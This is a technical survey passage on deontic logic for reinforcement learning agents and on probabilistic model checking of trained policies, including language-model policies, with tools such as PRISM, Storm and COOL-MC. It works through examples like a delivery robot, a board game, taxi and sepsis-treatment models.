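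For the strategic ought, the 2024 algorithm also begins with value iteration, then removes the non-optimal actions from every state and checks the PCTL formula in Storm. The method assumes a unique optimal policy. If each state has exactly one optimal action, the remaining model is the Markov chain of that policy, so the answer is correct.

Ties are common, however. In a grid, two routes around a wall may be equally long. If the algorithm keeps all the optimal actions, the result is a smaller MDP, and the check is correct only if its policies are exactly the reward-optimal policies of the original model. With discounting, they are. Let $V^*$ be the optimal value of a state. A policy that uses only optimal actions satisfies, for every $n$,

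$$V^*(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k<n}\gamma^k r_k\Big]+\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_n)].$$

The last term tends to 0 as $n$ grows, because $V^*$ is bounded and $\gamma<1$. The policy's rewards therefore add up to $V^*(s_0)$, so the policy is optimal. Conversely, a policy with a positive probability of ever taking a non-optimal action loses value there that it can't recover later. The argument also covers policies with memory and randomisation.

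Without discounting, the last term may never shrink. Suppose the delivery robot can also wait at no cost. Acting fast is worth 3.5, and waiting leads back to a state worth 3.5, so the algorithm treats both actions as optimal and keeps them. But a robot that always waits earns nothing. Every policy that earns 3.5 eventually acts fast and delivers with probability 0.9, so the robot ought to ensure $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$. The checker would report this obligation as false, because the reduced model includes the policy of waiting forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step is worth only 3.15, so the algorithm removes the waiting action.

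Rounding can cause the opposite error. If two actions tie exactly but their computed values differ slightly, the algorithm deletes one and may report an obligation that holds only for the action it kept. Keeping every action whose value is within numerical error of the best is safer. For a single probability bound, the algorithm may then miss an obligation but will not report a false one.

Ties also matter for formulas with several bounds, because PCTL evaluates each bound separately over all the remaining policies. The checker can therefore miss an obligation that every optimal policy meets, as in the earlier example of "at least 0.95 or below 0.95".

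### What the delivery robot ought to do

The original delivery robot gets the most reward by always acting fast, so by definition it ought to ensure $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$. It also ought to ensure $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.1}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{hurt}]$, which means that under this reward it is obliged to harm someone with probability at least 0.1. An operator who ran this check before training would know that the reward needed changing.

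The table gives the result of subtracting a penalty for harm, without discounting. The last two columns show the highest $p$ for which the robot ought to ensure $\mathrm{P}_{\ge p}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$.

| Penalty | Reward-optimal policies | One-step ought | Strategic ought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | all policies | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 | always slow | 0.95 | 1.00 |

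With a penalty of 7, the one-step ought is weaker because a robot that starts slow might still act fast on its second attempt. If the robot also discounts rewards by 0.9 per step, always acting fast becomes optimal again and both figures fall to 0.90.

These results depend only on the reward and the model, so they carry over to a trained agent only if it acts optimally. A nearly optimal agent can violate its obligations completely. With a penalty of 5.01, the expected reward is $3-0.001y$, where $y$ is still the probability that the robot ever acts fast. Always-slow is the only optimal policy, so the robot ought to deliver with probability 1. But always-fast earns only 0.001 less, and few learning algorithms would reliably detect the difference. An engineer who relies on an obligation should therefore check how much reward an agent would lose by violating it, and then check the trained policy.

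Obligations also depend on the model's probabilities. Suppose the penalty is 7 and acting fast causes harm with probability $p$. Acting fast is then worth $4-12p$, compared with 3 for always-slow, so the robot ought to act fast if $p$ is below $1/12$. The true probability is 0.1, but a robot that believed it to be 0.05 would act fast, which would be right given its belief. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines an agent's obligations by what maximises expected utility according to its beliefs. It also gives an axiom system and refers to results on soundness, completeness and decidability. EAU, in contrast, takes the probabilities from the MDP and relies on model checking.

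### After a violation

People often need to specify what an agent should do after it has done something wrong, as in "Don't hurt anyone, but if you do, call for help." The requirement to call for help is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after a violation. Such obligations are awkward to express in logics that define "ought" by what happens in ideal worlds. Nobody is hurt in an ideal world, so ideal worlds don't determine what an agent should do after an injury.

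EAU handles part of the problem well because it evaluates obligations at moments. In the original five-path example, the agent ought to ensure $B$, which requires $K_2$. If it takes $K_1$ instead, it reaches a new moment where $K_3$ is optimal and it ought to ensure $A$. The two obligations don't conflict, because they belong to different moments.

The agent's designer cannot write a conditional obligation as a single rule in EAU. The grammar allows a PCTL formula inside an "ought" but does not allow an "ought" inside a temporal operator, so "whenever someone is hurt, the robot ought to call for help" is not a formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave conditional obligations to future work. For now, an engineer can run the algorithm from the state after the violation, since it can start from any state. A strategic check from the initial state would not work, because it removes the non-optimal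 actions and therefore every state reachable only through a violation.

The answer from the later state is reliable only if the rewards there are well chosen. Suppose that after hurting someone, the robot can call for help or drive away, and neither action earns a reward. Both are optimal, so the robot has no obligation to call for help. A designer who expects harm to be rare may not think to reward good behaviour after it.

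### Finding the obligations worth reading

An engineer who doesn't know what to check could ask for all of an agent's obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that even a low limit on formula length can leave more than 100,000 formulas. Most random formulas are useless. One of their examples forbids the agent from having a probability of 0.8 or more of staying in a certain cell until it falls off a cliff, but the agent can never enter that cell because it is a wall.

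They therefore built a tool that learns what a particular person finds interesting. The person scores ten random obligations from 0 to 100. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the scores of other formulas, and a genetic algorithm searches for formulas that seem worth scoring next. The person scores one more formula in each of 20 rounds. The tool then proposes ten formulas with high predicted scores, and the model checker confirms that the agent has these obligations.

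Four computer science graduate students tried the tool on the small grid world described earlier, which contains a goal and a cliff. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. At the end, each student scored the tool's ten formulas mixed with ten new random ones. The tool's formulas scored 66 on average and the random ones 13. On average, 95 per cent of the formulas in a student's top quarter came from the tool.

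The difference is large, but random formulas are mostly trivial, so beating them is not very hard. The model's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores overall, but only 0.16 among the tool's own formulas. The model had learned to separate dull formulas from promising ones, but not to rank the promising ones. The study had four participants and used a grid without ethical content, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge, so it shows only that the method can work.

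Two of the formulas that the tool produced also show how easily a person can misread an obligation. One was

$$\otimes[\alpha\;\mathrm{cstit}:\neg\mathrm{P}_{\le0.6}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{goal}]].$$

One formula requires only that the agent still *could* reach the goal with probability above 0.6, because a negated upper bound means that some policy exceeds it. The formula does not oblige the agent to reach the goal with that probability, although it looks as if it does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the agent can meet this obligation whatever its first action is. The other formula obliges the agent to reach cell 15, next to the start, with probability at least 0.6. An agent that heads for that cell arrives on its first step with probability 0.7, so the formula is true whatever the agent does later. Unlike the first obligation, this one gives some information about the optimal first move.

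The tool had trouble learning that tight bounds are more interesting than loose ones. A model checker can find tight bounds without any learning. For a lower bound, the tightest threshold is the minimum probability over the optimal policies, which the model checker already computes.

### From obligations to better policies

The 2024 paper also deals with policies that do not meet an obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want designers to be able to determine what an agent ought to do, how its behaviour conflicts with that obligation, and how to change the policy to remove the conflict.

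*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) takes up a related problem, which is to find the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy a formula $\mathrm{P}_{\ge\lambda}[\Phi\,\mathrm{U}\,\Psi]$. Its algorithm is a variant of policy iteration:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula, found by maximising the probability of $\Phi\,\mathrm{U}\,\Psi$.
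2. Compute $x_s$, the probability of satisfying $\Phi\,\mathrm{U}\,\Psi$ from each state $s$ under the current policy.
3. In each state, allow only the actions $a$ with $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}\ge\lambda$. If no policy can satisfy $\Phi\,\mathrm{U}\,\Psi$ from that state, allow every action.
4. Switch to the best allowed action if it increases the reward, and repeat until nothing changes.

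The paper's main theorem is that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and is locally optimal: no change to a single action increases the reward without breaking the constraint. The algorithm ends because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies and every switch raises the reward.

The proof that every intermediate policy satisfies the formula has a gap. Step 3 tests an action as if the agent would take it once and then return to the old policy, but the new policy takes the action on every visit. Suppose the delivery robot can act fast or wait, must ensure $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.8}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$, and earns 1 for each step at "start" and nothing elsewhere. The algorithm begins with always-fast, which delivers with probability 0.9. Waiting once and then acting fast also delivers with probability 0.9, so waiting passes the test. With a discount factor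 of 0.9, always waiting raises the reward from 1 to 10, so the algorithm switches to a policy that delivers with probability 0. It never switches back, because acting fast would lower the reward. A shield that permits every action from which some continuation satisfies the formula has the same weakness.

An engineer can fix the algorithm by solving the equations for the new policy after each switch and undoing any switch that makes the formula false.

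The test can also be too strict. The formula has to hold only in the initial state, but step 3 requires a probability of at least $\lambda$ in every state from which the target is reachable. One of the paper's two test models has six states and describes a robot that must reach a certain state with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while an exhaustive search found one with a value of 78.71. The best policy reaches the target with probability 0.5 from the initial state but with probability 0 from another state, $s_4$. The algorithm's initial policy was already optimal except for its action in $s_4$, and the test in step 3 probably kept the algorithm from changing that action.

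The paper's remedy for poor local optima is to sometimes choose a random allowed action, even if it lowers the reward. In a second task on the same model, where the robot must reach a goal without first entering a hazard, the reward in one run fell from 149.71 to 149.53 before reaching the optimum of 168.42. Too much randomness prevents the policy from settling. The best setting for this task found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs. On the other test model, which has four states, the algorithm found the optimum without randomness.

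The algorithm also considers only deterministic memoryless policies. The paper's justification is that a deterministic optimal policy often exists, but that is mainly true without constraints. When the delivery robot has to deliver with probability at least 0.95, for example, this restriction lowers its best reward from 3.25 to 3. The paper leaves a guarantee of global optimality as an open problem. If randomised policies are allowed, linear programming over visit counts finds the global optimum directly for an undiscounted reward and a single reachability bound in a model whose runs end.

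### What the reward favours and what is right

In EAU, an agent ought to do whatever maximises its reward function, but maximising a badly chosen reward is not a duty in any ordinary sense. The delivery robot that ought, under EAU, to harm someone with probability 0.1 illustrates this objection.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that the logic is not committed to a particular ethical framework, and that "utilitarian" refers only to how it evaluates paths. They argue that whoever chooses a reward function builds values into it, often without noticing, and that the logic makes those values explicit. Their example is a self-driving car that may put others at risk to reduce the risk to its passengers. Other drivers need to know this to stay safe, and the car's designers need to know it to decide whether it is acceptable. On this view, it is useful to discover that the robot's reward obliges it to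 cause harm.

The reply works for the logic but less well for how its results are presented. Both papers say that an agent has an "ethical obligation", which a designer could easily take as approval. "The reward favours" would describe the same result without that risk.

Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give a more general account of what such statements mean. Philosophers distinguish normative domains, such as law, morality and self-interest, each with its own standards. An action can be legal and prudent and still be morally wrong. If a reward function represents an agent's self-interest, the optimal policy's actions are what the agent ought to do *given its self-interest*. To derive what the agent morally ought to do, an engineer needs a separate reward function that represents morality. Most rewards in reinforcement learning represent a task, so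 on this account the obligations that EAU derives from them are what the agent ought to do given that task.

Even a moral reward function would leave out much of what people expect from a moral judgement. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save a drowning child does the right thing, but the promise was still a reason to act otherwise, and it is why they owe an apology. A reward function adds such reasons into a single number per action, from which the separate reasons cannot be recovered. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the only justification an agent trained this way can give for a decision is that the decision maximised the reward. Obligations in EAU are easier to read than a table of numbers, but they are also overall verdicts, and the logic does not record the reasons behind them.

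Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise systems that combine a task reward with ethical constraints. Noothigattu and colleagues' program, for example, learns to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. It learns one policy from the game's score and another from demonstrations, and a third component switches between them. The reward inferred from the demonstrations mixes the game's aims with the intended moral penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that it is unclear how to apply moral terms to the result, since no reward function represents morality alone. They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values in a fixed order, although in real life their relative importance can change with the situation.

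The 2025 algorithm specifies the task and the constraint separately. In the example from *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a home-care robot earns more reward for finishing its tasks quickly, and a formula expresses norms such as giving medication after breakfast except on fasting days. If an obligation is whatever maximises some reward, the formula should correspond to a second, hidden reward, and the paper treats satisfying the formula as equivalent to maximising that reward.

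That goes beyond the definition of "ought", which requires every policy that maximises the hidden reward to satisfy the formula but allows other policies to satisfy it too. Satisfying the formula would be equivalent to maximising the hidden reward only if that reward gave every policy that satisfies the formula the same value and every other policy a lower one. No discounted reward can do this for the delivery robot's 0.95 requirement, as the earlier comparison of rewards and PCTL showed.

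The paper conjectures that some formulas have no equivalent reward. It argues that this leads to a circle, though it is not a philosophical difficulty in itself. One could assign values to whole paths instead of single steps, but someone then has to specify which paths should get which values, most naturally with a logical formula. "Ought" would then be defined by what is best, and "best" by a formula about what ought to happen. The paper concedes that this seems to make the hidden reward unnecessary, contrary to the basic idea of deriving obligations from utilities, and mentions that van Berkel and Lyon have developed a deontic stit logic without utilities. An engineer who imposes a constraint this way has to justify the formula itself, because it is not derived from a reward function.

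## Exact checks of trained policies on finite models

Trained networks rarely maximise their reward exactly, so an engineer must check the network itself as well as the obligations its reward implies. On a finite model, this requires no analysis of the network's weights, because the induced Markov chain depends only on which action the network selects in each state. PRISM, PRISM-games and Storm perform the model checking, and COOL-MC connects trained networks to Storm.

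### PRISM, PRISM-games and Storm

PRISM is both a model checker and a language for writing models, which Storm also reads. The delivery robot takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;                    // 0 start, 1 done, 2 hurt
  [fast] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
  [stay] s>0 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "done" = s=1;
label "hurt" = s=2;
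rewards "profit"
  [fast] true : 3.5;
  [slow] true : 1.5;
endrewards
```

Each command has an action name, a condition on the current state, and a list of possible state changes with their probabilities. In the first command, a robot at "start" can act fast, which leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 with probability 0.1. For the query `Pmax=? [F "done"]`, the model checker returns 1, the highest probability of eventually reaching "done" under any policy.

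A short text can describe a large model. Volk and colleagues use the example of a board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees, each with four pieces, before a raven has moved five steps. Four faces of the die each show a fruit, and the players pick a piece of that fruit if any is left. The fifth face lets them pick any fruit, and the sixth moves the raven. The PRISM version has one module each for the player, the trees and the raven. Commands in different modules execute together if they share an action name.

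Under its rules, the game has 22,469 states. Of these, 21,840 are unfinished positions, the product of $5^4-1=624$ combinations of remaining fruit, five positions of the raven, and seven possibilities for the die (not yet rolled, or showing one of six faces). The other 629 are finished positions.

Storm computes more than the standard probabilities and expected rewards:

| Question about the board game | Probability |
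|---|---|
| Winning, with the best policy | 0.631 |
| Winning, given that the raven gets within one step of the orchard | 0.320 |
| Picking all the cherries, with the policy that is best for this | 0.912 |
| Picking all the cherries, with the policy that is best for winning | 0.773 |
| Winning, if the die may be biased against the players | 0.432 |
| Winning, if the die may be biased in their favour | 0.796 |

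For the fourth row, Storm takes a policy it has already computed, applies it to the MDP, and checks a new property on the induced Markov chain. Checking a trained network is the same task, except that the policy comes from outside the model checker. In the last two rows, each face of the die can have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. Models with such ranges are called interval MDPs. Storm also handles models with unknown parameters and models in which the agent sees only part of the state.

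Storm can store a model as a table of transitions or as a decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated parts only once. The game has 44,954 transitions, but its diagram has 946 nodes. Storm can also merge states that behave alike, which removes 95 per cent of the game's states. Users can also choose the solution method. On this game, value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds, and their answers agreed to within a millionth.

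PRISM-games extends PRISM to stochastic games with several players and computes what a coalition can guarantee. However, Gross (2025) points out in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* that neither PRISM nor Storm alone could check a team of trained agents.

### Building only what the policy reaches

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented an open-source tool that takes a PRISM model, a trained policy and a PCTL formula. It builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time:

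1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state's variables to the network and read off the action it selects.
3. Add every state to which this action can lead, with the probabilities from the PRISM model, and ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state, except where the formula is already decided, for example because the robot has reached its goal.
5. When no new states appear, pass the chain to Storm.

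For a network that always chooses "fast", COOL-MC needs one query and finds three states. If the network always chooses "slow", the chain does not include the state "hurt". Leaving out unreached states does not affect the answer, because a run under the policy visits them with probability 0. The procedure ends because the model is finite and the tool processes each state only once.

COOL-MC only evaluates the network, so the number of layers and the type of architecture hardly matter. Methods that encode a network's weights as constraints slow down as the network grows. If the network selects an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the alphabetically first available action (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*). The guarantee therefore applies to the network combined with this rule, and the deployed controller has to include the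 same rule.

The original experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | Quantity | Result | States in whole model | States reached | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | probability of falling into the water | 0.18 | 17 | 14 | 0.25 |
| Taxi | probability of running out of fuel | 0 | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 |
| Stock market | probability of bankruptcy | 0 | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 |
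| Smart grid | probability of a blackout within 1,000 steps | 0.02 | 271 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | average steps until a collision | 470.73 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,332 |
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 | average steps until a collision | 546.18 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 4,223 |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 | average steps until a collision | failed | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | – |

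How much the method shrinks the model depends on the policy. The taxi visits about 3 per cent of the states in its model. The collision-avoidance agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles, and on the 10×10 grid its chain contains all $100^3$ states, one for every combination of the three positions. But the chain keeps only one action per state, which reduces the number of transitions from 118.6 million to 29.3 million. Storm could check this chain, though it ran out of memory on the whole model. On the 12×12 grid, even the chain was too large to check.

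On the two collision grids where the check succeeded, building the chain took more than 90 per cent of the time, and solving the equations was comparatively quick. Building the chain took about three milliseconds per state on the smaller grid.

### Policies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms produce a network that gives each action a probability. COOL-MC originally handled such a network by always taking its most probable action, which is called a deterministic safety estimate. This estimate can be wrong. If the delivery robot acts fast with probability 1/3 at every choice, its most probable action is slow. A robot that always acts slow delivers with probability 1, so that is the estimate, but the actual probability is 0.95.

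*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) changes two steps. The tool now keeps every action to which the network gives a positive probability, which first produces a smaller MDP. It then weights each action's transitions by that probability to get the induced Markov chain. For the robot, this chain gives the correct value, 0.95.

Gross and Spieker compared the new method with the estimate and with a check of the whole model, which gives the maximum over all policies:

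| Environment and event | Estimate | Exact result for the policy | Maximum over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.70 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.70 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.00 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.00 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.00 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.00 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.00 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

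In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall, and earns one point per level. The trained policy had an average reward of 76.22. Its estimated probability of a collision was 0, but the exact probability was 1. The policy's chain has as many states as the whole model, so its random choices can lead to any state. As with the robot that makes endless deliveries, a collision that always remains possible eventually happens with probability 1. The result therefore does not show whether the player collides after twenty steps or twenty million, but checking a formula with a deadline would.

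The avoidance policy also had a high average reward, 6,194, but the agent earned 100 for each step without a collision, so this corresponds to only about 62 steps. Its probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84, so it would fail almost any reasonable safety requirement. On Freeway, each crossing earns one point and ends the episode, so the average reward is an estimate of the success probability. The average over 100 training episodes was 0.78, compared with an exact value of 0.70. Chance alone could produce that difference.

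The whole-model checks were far faster because Storm did not have to query a network. When the whole model fits in memory, it makes sense to check it first, since every policy might meet the requirement. That check is not enough in these three cases, because the worst possible value is far from the trained policy's value or gives no assurance of safety.

### Teams that take turns

A team of trained agents that act in turn also induces a Markov chain. Gross's method adds a variable to the state that records whose turn it is. A program called the joint policy wrapper reads this variable and queries that agent's network. COOL-MC can then treat the team as a single policy and build the chain as before.

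One test was a simplified Pokémon battle between two trained agents. When each had five hit points and no healing potions left, the first agent won with probability 0.34 and the second with 0.66. COOL-MC needed 14 seconds for each result and found just over 200 states. With 20 hit points and one potion, it found 6,720 states and computed in 401 seconds that the first agent used its potion with probability 0.65. Storm ran out of memory on the whole model of that situation, which has 31.5 million states. For a battle from full strength, the whole model also exceeded the available memory, and COOL-MC had not finished after 24 hours.

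The first agent's 0.34 is its chance against one particular opponent. If the opponent learns a new policy, the engineer has to repeat the check. PRISM-games can compute the probability that the first agent can guarantee against every opponent, which could be much lower.

The largest reduction in model size came from a game in which each agent repeatedly chooses between a safer and a riskier option. Each agent is either still in the game or out of it, so the whole model at least doubles in size with every added agent. Storm could check the whole model for up to 23 agents, which gave about 100 million states. The trained agents never chose the riskier option, and the chain for 100 of them had only 100 states. COOL-MC took 296 seconds to build and check this chain, mostly because each query took longer with more agents.

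In a third game, three agents collect coins worth 100 points each on a 4×4 grid, and a collision ends the game. Two of the agents averaged 112 and 118 points, but collisions ended 36 per cent of games.

The method has no expected-reward operator because the joint policy does not separate the agents' rewards. For stochastic policies, it takes the most probable action, so it has the same weakness as the deterministic estimates.

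### A treatment policy for sepsis

When an engineer can check the whole model as well as the trained policy, the model's result helps to interpret the policy's. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked both for ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The model has 717 states, most of them clusters of similar patient conditions. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

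Across all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, and the trained network reached the maximum. The chain induced by its policy had all 717 states of the full model but 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821. Checking the full model also showed that every policy leads to a state of severe organ dysfunction with probability at least 0.4428. No network, however it is trained, could therefore meet a requirement to keep that probability below 0.4.

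The network's perfect score is not very surprising, because the network first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed from the whole model. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The experiment shows that a network with four layers of 512 neurons can reproduce a known solution. The same training would be impossible for a model too large for Storm to solve.

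Gross then removed the network's 47 inputs one at a time and checked each altered policy again. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered most, and in a separate test it was the most important input in 93.4 per cent of states. The network may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Within the model this does not reduce survival, which is already optimal. It could harm a patient who does not resemble any of the clusters, and the survival figure does not reflect that risk.

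### Language models as policies

A language model can also choose the actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC so that it turns each state into a written prompt, sends the prompt to a language model and extracts an action from the reply. Four restrictions keep the check finite:

- The environment is a PRISM model with finitely many states.
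- The model must choose from a fixed list of actions, and a default rule deals with unusable replies.
- Each prompt describes only the current state, so there is no growing conversation for the model to remember.
- A fixed random seed makes the model give the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt.

The guarantee applies to this combination of model, prompt, default rule and seed. Rewording the prompt creates a new policy, which needs a new check. The method for random policies could remove the need for a fixed seed, but it requires the probability of each action. Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide the token probabilities needed to calculate this.

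The experiments used five small open models that run on a single local machine, and compared them with trained networks:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the frozen lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
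| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's policy looks the safest on the frozen lake because it never falls into the water, but it also never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states, while the shortest route from start to goal passes through seven squares. The chain's ten transitions match those of an agent that always chooses "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge. The zeros in the other columns need similar caution, because a trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt, and the taxi prompt asked the models only to avoid running out of fuel, without mentioning passengers.

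Language models are also slow to query. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of the frozen lake, or about 15 minutes per state. Llama took about one second per state on the stock market. Even at that speed, querying a million states would take more than 11 days.

A language model can avoid these repeated queries by writing a policy once. In the weight-space experiments, Gross gave two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM code, the formula and the shape of a small neural network. The language model then wrote every weight as a number. This is feasible because simple networks can express rules exactly. With $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$ and a whole-number input $f$, such as the fuel level,

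$$\mathrm{relu}(f-c+1)-\mathrm{relu}(f-c)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } f\ge c\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so two neurons can test whether the taxi has at least $c$ units of fuel. Further neurons combine such tests into rules for choosing actions. COOL-MC checks the finished network like any other. If the network fails, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and edits the weights.

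The first network reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs, which covered the frozen lake, a taxi that must complete two jobs, and the stock market. These problems are small, with at most 14,551 states. The PRISM models are public, so the language models' training data may have included them or policies for them.

A harder requirement gave more informative results. The taxi had to complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel:

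$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\neg(\text{passenger}\wedge\text{fuel}<4)\;\mathrm{U}\;\text{jobs}=2].$$

The six networks written only to complete two jobs all did so with probability 1, but two of them satisfied this formula with probability 0. When the language models were given the formula, all six runs ended with a network that satisfied it. In one of those runs, the first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states but satisfied the formula with probability 1. The language model was then given a list of the network's mistakes and corrected them until 98.4 per cent of the network's choices were optimal, but the corrected network satisfied the formula with probability 0. The language model repaired it after one round of feedback from the model checker.

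Both results are possible because a policy visits only some of the states. Mistakes in unvisited states have no effect, but one mistake in a state that every run passes through can make every run fail. A test that scores decisions individually would have ranked the worse network higher. Success on one task also did not guarantee success on a longer one. When Gross checked the same six two-job networks on three jobs, four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

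*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same logic to text. It represents a language model's output as a Markov chain in the PRISM language and uses PCTL to express which kinds of output the model might reach. Such a chain can cover only a small part of what a model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion texts of just three tokens, so a finite and manageable chain has to limit both the length of the text and the choices at each step.

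### Where exact checking stops

The most familiar obstacle is the number of states. Adding a fifth kind of fruit to the board game, with its own tree and its own face on the die, would raise the number of states from 22,469 to about 128,000, and ten kinds would raise it to about 645 million. Engineers call this growth "state explosion". Building only the states reachable under the policy helps when the policy keeps to a small region, as in the taxi example. It helps much less when random events can take the agent almost anywhere, as in collision avoidance, or when the policy itself acts at random.

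Someone also has to write the model, including its probabilities. For a board game, these come from the rules. For sepsis, researchers estimated them from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and treatment has changed since. Small errors in the probabilities can change the results substantially. In the board game, if the probability of each die face can change by at most 1/36, the best chance of winning ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. Interval MDPs make this uncertainty explicit, but the engineer still has to justify the intervals.

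Agents often train in a simulator that is separate from the PRISM model. Gross and colleagues trained their frozen-lake policy in a standard simulator and checked it on a PRISM version of the same task. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the two. If the simulator's ice is more slippery than the model's, or if the squares are numbered differently, the check evaluates the policy under conditions it wasn't trained for. An engineer can avoid this mismatch by training inside the PRISM model, which COOL-MC can run as a simulator for the learning algorithm. The model would still differ from the real world. The video games in these experiments, for example, are simplified versions written in PRISM, so the results do not carry over to the original games.

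Imprecise sensors are easier to handle. Suppose a taxi cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10. COOL-MC can allow every action that the network would select at any of these levels. This produces an MDP instead of a Markov chain. The minimum and maximum probabilities of an event in this MDP bound its actual probability, whichever of these readings the network receives.

The tool can check a memoryless policy even if the agent sees only part of the state. It works out what the agent would observe in each state and gives that to the network. The taxi prompts, for instance, contained only the position and the fuel level. COOL-MC does not support policies with memory, which are harder to check because the chain would have to track the memory too. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of real numbers that may never repeat exactly, so the search for new states might never end. An engineer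 can instead add selected facts about the past to the state, but each addition enlarges the model.

Storm can analyse partially observable models directly, but it then searches for the best policy instead of checking a trained one. In a version of the board game where someone secretly steals fruit before the start, players win with probability up to 0.666 if they can see what fruit is left and up to 0.660 if they cannot.

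COOL-MC also needs finitely many states and actions. Users have to round values such as a car's speed or a robot's joint angle to a grid before the tool can build a chain, and a result for the grid may not hold for the values in between.

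## Proved bounds for neural policies on continuous state spaces

COOL-MC can check a pendulum only by rounding its angle and speed, because these are real numbers and no tool can query a network in infinitely many states. If every action has finitely many possible outcomes, a program can still compute the probability of failure over $k$ steps from one exact starting position, by enumerating the possible histories and adding up the probabilities of those that end in failure. But an operator needs a guarantee for a whole range of starting angles, and each of the infinitely many angles in that range has its own tree of histories.

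Abstraction methods divide the states into finitely many regions and analyze all the states in a region together. States in the same region may behave differently, so the result is usually a bound on the probability of failure instead of its exact value.

### From states to regions

Suppose the delivery robot makes two deliveries in an aisle whose width stays the same. Its network selects the fast action on the first delivery only if the aisle is narrower than two metres, and on the second only if the aisle is at least two metres wide. Otherwise it selects the slow action until the delivery succeeds. Whatever the width, the robot plans exactly one fast delivery, so the probability of harm is 0.1.

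Suppose an engineer puts all widths into a single region. The robot might act fast or slow on each delivery, depending on a width that the abstraction does not record. The abstraction is therefore an MDP whose choices represent the missing width, even though the policy determines the robot's action once the width is known. The maximum probability of harm in this MDP is $1-0.9^2=0.19$, because the MDP allows the aisle to be narrow for the first delivery and wide for the second. A real aisle keeps the same width, so 0.19 is a valid upper bound but not the true value. The minimum, 0, is a valid lower bound. Splitting the region at two metres makes both bounds 0.1.

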